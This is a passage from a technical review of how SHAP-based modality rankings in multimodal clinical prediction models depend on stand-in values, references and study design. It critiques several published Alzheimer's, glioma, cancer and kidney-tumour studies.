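Retraining without the scans can't show whether a hospital's existing model uses them, because it produces a different model. It also hides the contribution of redundant modalities, as in the wine example. And since two training runs on the same data can give different results, a small drop in performance after retraining may be due to chance.

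### Uncertainty intervals

Published scores often have error bars, but these may cover only one source of uncertainty. Gat and colleagues' standard deviations, usually below half a point, come from repeating the shuffles. More shuffles would make them smaller but would not show how much the score changes with new test cases or a retrained model.

Chandy and colleagues instead estimate how much a modality's importance varies between people. They train their predictors on half of the development data and calculate each modality's performance-based Shapley value for every person in the other half. They can't calculate this value for a new person, whose true outcome is unknown, so they estimate a range that should contain it with a chosen probability, given that person's characteristics.

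This range treats the trained predictors as fixed, so it does not include the uncertainty from retraining. The paper's method for choosing modalities ranks them by the upper end of the range, so a wider range can raise a modality's rank. For example, a modality that might help by 0.5 or hurt by 0.5 would rank above one that reliably helps by 0.2.

The method was applied to data from 557 people in an Alzheimer's study to predict a cognitive score from amyloid scans, tau scans and cortical thickness on MRI. The results differed sharply between groups. MRI had a p-value of 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. Amyloid had p-values near zero for people with Alzheimer's disease and those without impairment, but 1.00 for those with mild cognitive impairment.

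These p-values probably overstate the certainty. The test treats about 175 values from one fitted curve as independent measurements, and the table contains 36 tests with no stated correction for multiple comparisons. The test is also one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00, which Chandy and colleagues read as a lack of significance, means that the average estimate was well below zero and that adding the modality seemed to make predictions worse. Overfitting could explain this, since there were only about 175 people to train on.

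### How the stand-in changes a SHAP ranking

SHAP also runs the model with inputs missing, so it has the same problem as the removal tests. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a scan part and a notes part. The scan adds 4 points for half of the patients and 6 for the others. The notes add or subtract 2 points, equally often, and every stand-in for the notes adds zero.

The scan's SHAP value is then the points from the patient's scan minus the points from its stand-in:

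| Stand-in for the scan | Points it adds | Scan's mean absolute SHAP value | Notes' mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (a black image) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Average of all scans | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Mask token | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Other patients' scans | 4 or 6 | 1 | 2 |

Scans rank first when zeros or the average scan replace a removed scan, and notes rank first when the mask token or other patients' scans replace it. The ranking changes even though the model and its predictions on real patients are the same in every row. Swapping one patient's scan for another's changes the score by at most 2 points, while swapping the notes changes it by up to 4, so the last two rows, which rank notes first, better reflect what separates patients.

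Replacing a modality with zeros does not always represent its absence. Kong and colleagues note that filling a gap in standardised data with zeros treats a missing face as an average face. Nguyen and colleagues' SHAP analysis replaced each removed modality with an all-zero embedding, which no real patient could produce because their encoders scale every embedding to length one.

Replacing a modality with its average can be just as unrealistic. The average of many brain scans is a blur, and the model in the example gives it 9 points, more than it gives any real scan. A mask token is more reasonable if it appeared often in training, because the model has learned what to predict without the modality. If the token never appeared in training, its effect could be anything.

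Values drawn from other patients are real inputs, but marginal SHAP can still combine them in unrealistic ways, and conditional SHAP can assign importance to inputs that the model ignores. No replacement for missing inputs is correct for every purpose, so researchers should report which one they used when they publish a ranking.

### A dementia study with hidden tests

The stand-in matters even more when a patient's own data are incomplete, as in Kamalov's dementia study of October 2026. Of its 307 patients, 91 developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model combined six modalities. Kamalov always kept the cognitive tests and demographic details, and hid every combination of the four costly modalities (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal-fluid tests and APOE genotype), which gives 15 patterns of missing data.

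For each pattern, Kamalov calculated exact Shapley values φ_k with the six modalities as players. The share of credit that goes to the set M of hidden modalities is

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}|\phi_k|}$$

The study compared five ways of handling a hidden test and two references for the Shapley calculation. One reference replaces each absent modality with its average value, and the other replaces it with values drawn from other patients.

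| What the model receives for a hidden test | AUROC | Credit to hidden tests, average as reference | Credit to hidden tests, other patients as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average value | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Twenty estimates based on the patient's other data | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| The average value and a flag for "missing" | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| A learned placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
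| Nothing | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

If the six modalities had split the credit equally, the hidden tests would have received 36% of it on average, and 67% when all four were hidden. With other patients as the reference, their actual shares were smaller but still well above zero, at 12% to 23% on average and 28% to 45% when all four were hidden. Accuracy would not have revealed the differences between the five methods, because it was nearly the same for all of them.

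Kamalov expected the placeholder and the method that supplies nothing to give hidden tests little or no credit, but the results did not support this. The flag gave hidden tests the smallest share of credit, though when other patients were the reference, the difference from those two methods was not statistically significant.

The tests the model relied on more received more credit. When PET was the only hidden test, it received 7% to 21% of the credit, compared with 2% to 3% for genotype. When Kamalov restored the hidden results, the predicted probability changed by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases for PET but only 3% to 10% for genotype.

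### Why the zero is an artefact

The score of 0.000 in the first row matches the ideal result, but any model would get it, even one that used only PET. The stand-in for a hidden PET scan is the same average value as the reference, so PET changes nothing in any subset and its Shapley value is zero.

With other patients as the reference, SHAP compares the model's output for the average PET value with its average output over many patients' PET values. The two are equal in a linear model but can differ in a non-linear one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for patients with clear scans and 50% for those with amyloid deposits. If the groups are the same size, the average prediction is 30%. If the model predicts 20% for the average PET value, which is halfway between the groups, the hidden scan receives a contribution of −10 percentage points. Kamalov's PET data include a yes/no entry for amyloid,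 whose average is a fraction that no patient can have.

Kamalov also says, in describing the method, that a modality left out of a subset is replaced with the same substitute the model received for a hidden test. That would give a zero for all five methods, so the reported figures must come from the two references. Kamalov recommends always stating the reference and using other patients as the default reference.

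### Whether a hidden test can deserve credit

The importance assigned to a test whose result was hidden can still accurately describe the model. Kamalov points out that the value substituted for a missing result may carry useful information about the population, or that the absence of a test may be informative. In ordinary records, for example, whether someone had a PET scan depended on the study phase, the site and the person's consent.

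That second explanation fits ordinary records better than it fits the main experiment. Kamalov trained the models on people with complete records, and the placeholder and no-input methods hid modalities at random during training, so the absence of a test was unrelated to the patient's outcome. Hidden tests may have received credit for another reason, which a small example can show.

Suppose that half of all patients have poor memory scores, and that 80% of them have amyloid deposits, compared with 20% of the others. The risk of dementia is 60% with deposits and 10% without, whatever the memory score. For a patient with poor memory and no PET scan, the best prediction is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. A model that handles missing scans perfectly would give these outputs, with other patients' data standing in for whatever is absent from the Shapley calculation:

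| Inputs from this patient | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 35% |
| Poor memory score | 35% |
| PET marked as missing | 35% |
| Both | 50% |

Each input gets a Shapley value of 7.5 points, so PET gets half the credit even though this patient never had a PET scan. All the information about the patient came from the memory score. PET shares the credit because the model relies on the memory score only when the scan is missing, which makes the 15 points an interaction between the two inputs.

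An engineer could use this result, since the "missing" mark changes how the model treats the memory score. But a doctor who reads the 7.5 points as a finding from a scan would be misled. The points also don't help the doctor decide whether to order a scan. A real scan would either raise the prediction from 50% to 60% or lower it to 10%, and the doctor can't predict either change from the credit given to the missing scan.

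Kamalov found this second mistake in reports that language models wrote from the attribution tables. Some reports included the claim, for example, that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small. Without a check against the prognostic model, only 27% to 41% of the statements by three openly available language models about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct. Accuracy rose to 69% when the system restored the test, ran the prognostic model and sent wrong statements back for correction.

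Restoring a test shows how far the prediction moves, but not whether it becomes more accurate. Restoring PET moved the prediction by at least 10 percentage points in more than a quarter of Kamalov's cases. Yet the models' average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.90 with tests hidden and only about 0.91 with complete data.

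## Published studies that report both SHAP rankings and accuracy

Few clinical papers report everything needed to compare a SHAP ranking with predictive power: each modality's accuracy on its own, the accuracy lost when it is removed, and its SHAP rank. Among the papers that report nearly all of this, the most accurate modality ranks first in some, and a much weaker one ranks first in others.

### An Alzheimer's model that ranks genes above cognitive tests

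*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Mashhadi and Marinescu, 2025) reports all three. Its model distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, using data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Each of seven classifiers takes data from one modality and outputs two probabilities, one for Alzheimer's and one for normal. A small neural network called the fusion model combines these 14 numbers into a diagnosis. The paper applies SHAP only to the fusion model, where each modality has two features, so differences in the number of features can't distort the ranking.

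The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy people. Guessing scores 50%, and the fusion model with all seven modalities scores 94.3%.

| Modality | SHAP rank | Accuracy alone | Removal loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes (APOE4) | 1 | 58.0% | 1.2 |
| PET scan | 2 | 85.8% | 1.1 |
| MRI scan | 3 | 82.2% | 0.7 |
| Cognitive tests | 4 | 95.2% | 3.0 |
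| Volume of brain regions | 5–7 | 77.6% | 0.4 |
| Cortical thickness | 5–7 | 66.6% | 0.7 |
| Cortical surface area | 5–7 | 62.2% | 0.6 |

SHAP ranks genes first and cognitive tests fourth, although genes are the weakest modality alone and cognitive tests are the strongest. Removing cognitive tests also lowers accuracy the most. The 95.2% accuracy is probably inflated, because ADNI uses two of the cognitive model's scores, the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Clinical Dementia Rating, to assign diagnoses. Even so, a clinic that chose its tests from the SHAP chart would make a bad mistake by ordering a genotype before a memory test.

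Apart from the cognitive tests, the inputs rank almost exactly the same by SHAP as by the accuracy lost when each is removed. The main question is therefore why the cognitive tests rank so low by SHAP.

### Whether genes add information the others lack

Mashhadi and Marinescu attribute the genes' first-place ranking to information in the gene score that the scans and cognitive tests don't capture. Their accuracy figures give this little support. Removing genes lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, about the same as removing PET, which they describe as largely redundant with MRI. When the cognitive tests have already been removed, removing genes lowers accuracy only from 91.3% to 91.2%. If genes held useful information that the other modalities lacked, one would expect removing them to lower accuracy at least as much when the best modality is missing.

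The cognitive tests alone also score higher (95.2%) than the full fusion model (94.3%). The gap is smaller than the spread between test folds (1.3 points), and the two figures may come from different patients, since the fusion test set includes only people with all seven kinds of data. Still, there is no sign that adding genes or any other data improves on the cognitive tests alone.

The gene score may well be nearly unrelated to the other six, because people carry APOE4 from birth and so it doesn't measure how far the disease has progressed. But a coin toss would also be unrelated to the other six, and SHAP values don't show whether the gene score is any more informative than that, because they are calculated without the true diagnoses.

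According to the paper, PET and MRI also get lower SHAP values because they overlap, so each adds little once the other is present. Yet both rank above the cognitive tests. Removing both scans lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, which is less than removing PET alone. If each scan could make up for the loss of the other, one would expect removing both to lower accuracy more.

These differences may be too small to interpret. The paper reports ±0.02 for most of the fusion accuracies but doesn't give a unit. If that means two percentage points, only the loss for cognitive tests is clearly larger.

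Two sets of removal results also conflict. With one randomly chosen modality missing, the fusion model reportedly scores 94.1%. But removing any particular modality gives 93.9% or less, and the average over all seven is 93.2%. The two experiments can't have tested the same model in the same way. Replacing the fusion network with a majority vote among the seven classifiers gives more consistent figures (88.2% and 87.7%). With the vote, too, removing the cognitive tests lowers accuracy the most, by 4.1 points.

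Some of the accuracy lost when a modality is removed may not be due to lost information. When Mashhadi and Marinescu replaced the missing PET scans with synthetic ones generated from the same patients' MRI scans, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.9%. The synthetic scans contain no information about the patients that wasn't already in the MRI scans. So more than half of the 1.1-point loss from removing PET comes either from how the fusion model handles a missing score or from details in the MRI scans that the MRI classifier didn't use. The 1.2-point loss from removing genes could have a similar cause.

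### Four explanations the paper leaves open

Redundancy is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it is probably not the whole one. The other six scores all track the current state of the disease, so credit splitting could leave each of them below an independent gene score. In the earlier redundancy example, however, each copy also had a lower removal loss than the weak input, because the other copies held the same information. Here, the cognitive tests have the highest removal loss.

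The spread of the scores and the choice of reference may matter more. The gene classifier's only input is whether a person carries APOE4, so it can output only two scores. Suppose half the people have Alzheimer's, each classifier makes errors equally often in people with and without the disease, and its probabilities match its accuracy. The gene score is then 0.58 or 0.42, while a typical cognitive score is about 0.95 or 0.05.

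| Score | Mean distance from the average score (0.50) | Mean distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive tests | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In a linear fusion model, an input's mean absolute SHAP value is its weight times its mean distance from the reference. Genes would need more than five times the weight of the cognitive tests to rank first if the reference were the average patient, but any larger weight would be enough if the reference were zero. With a zero reference, most of the genes' SHAP value would come from having a gene score, regardless of what the score was.

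The paper doesn't state the SHAP reference. It reports that the weights in the first layer of the fusion network are almost uniform across modalities, which makes a fivefold difference look unlikely, although three more layers follow. A reference of zero would fit these facts well, but only a new calculation could confirm it.

The fourth possible explanation is how the model was trained. At each step, Mashhadi and Marinescu masked between zero and five of the seven scores to teach the model to cope with missing data. If each number was equally likely, the model had to learn to diagnose without the cognitive score in about 36% of steps. SHAP averages over the different orders in which the scores can be added, and genes come before the cognitive tests in half of them. If SHAP used the same mask to stand in for the tests, it partly measured how the model diagnoses people who never took them.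 Kamalov's dementia study found a similar dependence on how a model handles missing data. Masking could therefore narrow the gap between the cognitive tests and the other scores, but it doesn't explain why genes would overtake PET.

Some of this would be easy to check. The standard deviations of the seven scores would show how much the spread matters, and repeating SHAP with other patients as the reference would test the effect of using zeros. Measuring the fusion model's accuracy on all 128 subsets of the seven scores would give performance-based Shapley values for the same model.

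### Glioma models with similar shares and different accuracy

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) compares four fusion models, whereas the Alzheimer's study has one. All four were trained to predict survival in 575 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope slides of the tumour and RNA measurements of its gene activity. The researchers applied InterSHAP to the predicted log-risk, replacing a missing modality with its average.

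| Fusion model | C-index | Slides | RNA | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple concatenation | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

The C-index (concordance index) is the chance that a model puts two patients in the right order of risk. It ranges from mediocre to good across models, while the SHAP shares stay near 40% for slides and 55% for RNA. You can't identify the weak model from its shares, because they don't depend on how long the patients actually lived.

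Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models improve by adding up complementary signals, not by learning joint patterns. The low interaction shares fit this conclusion, especially in the bilinear model, which is designed to multiply the two modalities together. But the shares can't show which modality the improvement came from. The models might have learned to use the RNA data better. Scores for slide-only and RNA-only models would help, but the paper reports only that every fusion model outperformed them.

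The paper also reports that more accurate models have less interaction, but with four models, a rank correlation as strong as the reported one (−0.80) would arise by chance a third of the time. In a separate cross-validation, the simple model's interaction share was 1.05% instead of 4.82%, a bigger change than any difference between the four designs. The interaction share also depends on the reference. Replacing missing data with zeros instead of averages raised it from 3% to 12% in the cross-attention model.

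The paper's formulas give an interaction share of one third for data in which neither modality has any effect alone, but the researchers report 99.7% on such data. Their code presumably removes the interaction from each modality's own share, as the original InterSHAP does. The interaction between RNA and slides is low enough that RNA would rank ahead of slides under either calculation.

### Swedish cancer records

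Agreement between the SHAP and accuracy rankings can vary even within one study. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026) used hospital records from Stockholm to predict a month ahead whether a cancer would spread. They trained separate models for four cancers on four modalities: clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and "static" data such as age and other illnesses. The table gives the AUROC of each modality alone.

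| Cancer (patients) | Notes | Laboratory | Static | Medications | First by SHAP | Last by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (743) | 0.804 | 0.685 | 0.677 | 0.581 | Static | Laboratory |
| Colon (387) | 0.704 | 0.542 | 0.540 | 0.530 | Notes | Laboratory |
| Lung (870) | 0.829 | 0.655 | 0.635 | 0.603 | Notes | Laboratory |
| Prostate (1,890) | 0.791 | 0.715 | 0.622 | 0.614 | Medications | Static |

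Notes are clearly the best single modality for all four cancers. SHAP also ranks notes first for colon and lung cancer, but for breast and prostate cancer it ranks medications first, although they are the weakest modality alone. Two matches out of four is weak evidence of agreement, because choosing the top modality at random for each cancer would produce at least two matches in about a quarter of such studies. The mismatch is more consistent for laboratory results, which are the second-best single modality for all four cancers but rank last by SHAP for three.

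The study doesn't report how much performance the fusion model loses when a modality is removed. It includes a simpler model that combines everything except the notes, and that model's AUROC is 0.17 to 0.24 lower than the fusion model's. The two models also differ in other ways, but the gap is large for all four cancers, including the two for which SHAP doesn't rank notes first.

Rugolon and colleagues tested whether their SHAP values describe the model, which most clinical papers don't do. They drew deletion curves by masking each case's features from highest to lowest SHAP value, from lowest to highest, and at random. Masking the top features first changed the output sooner for colon, lung and prostate cancer, as it should if the values describe the model. For breast cancer, the curves for the two ranked orders almost coincided.

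The researchers call this at least moderate faithfulness and suggest that the breast model spreads its information evenly over many features. That is possible, but the breast ranking would then carry little information about which features matter. Static data may therefore rank first because of an attribution error. The prostate ranking passed the test, which makes it more plausible that the prostate model relies heavily on medications. However, the test concerns single features, and even when those are ranked well, summing their SHAP values by modality can give a misleading order of modalities.

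A SHAP ranking can correctly reflect both what a model relies on and what makes it accurate, and still mislead. Rugolon and colleagues also reran the fusion models after deleting every sentence that mentioned metastasis or a tumour-stage code. The AUROC for colon cancer fell from 0.820 to 0.729, while the other three AUROCs hardly changed. Ranking notes first in the colon model was correct, but notes were useful partly because some doctors had already written down their suspicions.

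### Rankings that depend on the sum or the accuracy measure

In a study of thyroid nodules, which group of features ranks first depends on whether one totals or averages the SHAP values. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Application of transformer attention mechanism-based multimodal deep learning model*, combined ultrasound images with nine clinical features and 1,282 radiomics features, which are computed measurements of an image's texture and shape. They used SHAP to compare the clinical and radiomics features. Radiomics features made up 56.5% of the total and clinical features 43.5%, but the average clinical feature scored about 110 times as high as the average radiomics feature.

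The accuracy results favour the clinical data. On 85 patients from a second hospital, clinical data alone had an AUC of 0.786 and radiomics 0.765, a difference far too small to trust with so few patients. Adding each to the images gives clearer evidence. At the second hospital, adding clinical data raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.811, while adding radiomics lowered it to 0.751. On 122 validation patients from the first hospital, adding clinical data raised the AUC from 0.648 to 0.892, while adding radiomics raised it only to 0.659. The absolute sum therefore gives the wrong order here and the mean per feature gives the right one, but the groups have 1,282 and nine features, so group size probably explains much of both results.

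In other studies, whether the SHAP and accuracy rankings agree depends on the accuracy measure. Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability*, predicted cancer survival from slides and gene activity. In their breast cancer model, slide features had the highest SHAP values. Across the four cancers they studied, models using only gene activity generally had a higher C-index than models using only slides, so the two rankings seem to disagree.

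But 94% of the breast cancer cases were censored, meaning follow-up ended without a death from the disease. The ordinary C-index tends to be too high in such data. After a correction for censoring, slides were slightly ahead overall, and for breast cancer the slide-only model beat every other model, including the fusion models. SHAP and standalone accuracy therefore agree when the corrected measure is used.

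Eijpe and colleagues ranked individual features, not whole modalities. Their model has 16 slide features and a larger number of gene pathways, some of which share genes. SHAP could therefore have split credit among the overlapping pathways, which would have lowered gene activity in the ranking.

### A framework that divides up AUROC

Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, calculated performance-based Shapley values instead, using hospital records from 6,485 patients. Their framework, HAIM, uses 11 data sources in four modalities: tables, time series, text and images. For each of 12 prediction tasks, they trained a separate model on every combination of the sources allowed for that task, 14,324 models in all, and used AUROC on test data as the value function.

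Images contributed most to diagnosing chest conditions, and time series, such as heart rate and laboratory results, contributed most to predicting length of stay and death within 48 hours. Soenksen and colleagues based these rankings on predictive power, and set the AUROC with no data to 0.5, the value for guessing.

The study calculated each modality's AUROC by averaging over the models for its sources. If one image source scored 0.80 and another 0.60, images would count as 0.70, even though a hospital could use only the better source. The study also excluded radiology reports from the chest tasks because the diagnoses came from those reports. This was sensible, but it left heart-test reports as the only text, so the low rank of text on those tasks is weak evidence about clinical text in general.

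Accuracy-based rankings can also change with the design of the fusion model. In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether kidney tumours in 967 patients were malignant. They didn't publish a SHAP ranking of modalities, but they left out each modality in turn under three fusion designs.

| Modality | AUC alone | Loss, early fusion | Loss, middle fusion | Loss, late fusion |
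|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables | 0.758 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Text of the scan report | 0.746 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Tumour details taken from the report | 0.716 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.011 |

Clinical variables matter most in early fusion, which joins the data before the classifier, and text matters most in the other two fusion methods. The tumour details always matter least, probably because a language model extracted them from the same reports. The difference between clinical variables and text is small compared with the variation between training folds, which reached 0.07 in some versions. A SHAP ranking might therefore disagree with the order for one fusion method and agree with the order for another.

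### Small samples, few seeds and selected runs

A published study can be as hard to interpret when its SHAP and accuracy rankings agree as when they disagree. In the wearable-sensor study, the two rankings matched, although motion and thermal data were nearly equal in accuracy and far apart by SHAP.

In Nguyen and colleagues' model, which predicts who carries APOE4, blood metabolites also ranked first both by accuracy when used alone (62%) and by SHAP score (0.449). Structural MRI had the second-highest accuracy alone (55%) but ranked below blood counts, gut bacteria and inflammatory markers by SHAP. The researchers attribute the difference to interactions between modalities, which SHAP takes into account but standalone accuracy doesn't.

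Chance is at least as good an explanation. Each of the ten runs tested only four of the 23 participants, so each accuracy comes from 40 predictions. About 25 were correct with metabolites, 22 with MRI, and 17 with the worst modality. The same people appear in several test sets, so these predictions provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would. Nguyen and colleagues call their rankings of brain regions and blood markers exploratory.

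The paper's ten runs are numbered 1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 14, 17 and 19. It calls them "selected" but doesn't explain the selection. The reason may be innocent, such as making sure every participant was tested at least once, but including the missing runs could change both the accuracies and the ranking.

The other studies have more patients but not many more training runs. Xu and colleagues used one fixed random seed, and Swift and colleagues used five. Mashhadi and Marinescu averaged over five folds but did not report how much the SHAP order varied between folds. Retraining can reverse a ranking, so a published order may be only one of several that the same data would produce.

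These studies also have no known correct ranking to check SHAP against, so a disagreement between SHAP and accuracy could come from the model or from an attribution error. Swapping one modality between patients would help to distinguish these causes. Mashhadi and Marinescu could do this with seven short lists of scores, without training any models.

Counting published cases also can't show how often the SHAP and accuracy rankings disagree, because researchers decide whether to run SHAP, how to add up the values and whether to publish the result. They can easily include a chart that ranks a sensible modality first as support for a model, and leave out one that looks absurd. On the other hand, a strange ranking attracts attention once published, as the gene score's does. These selection effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.
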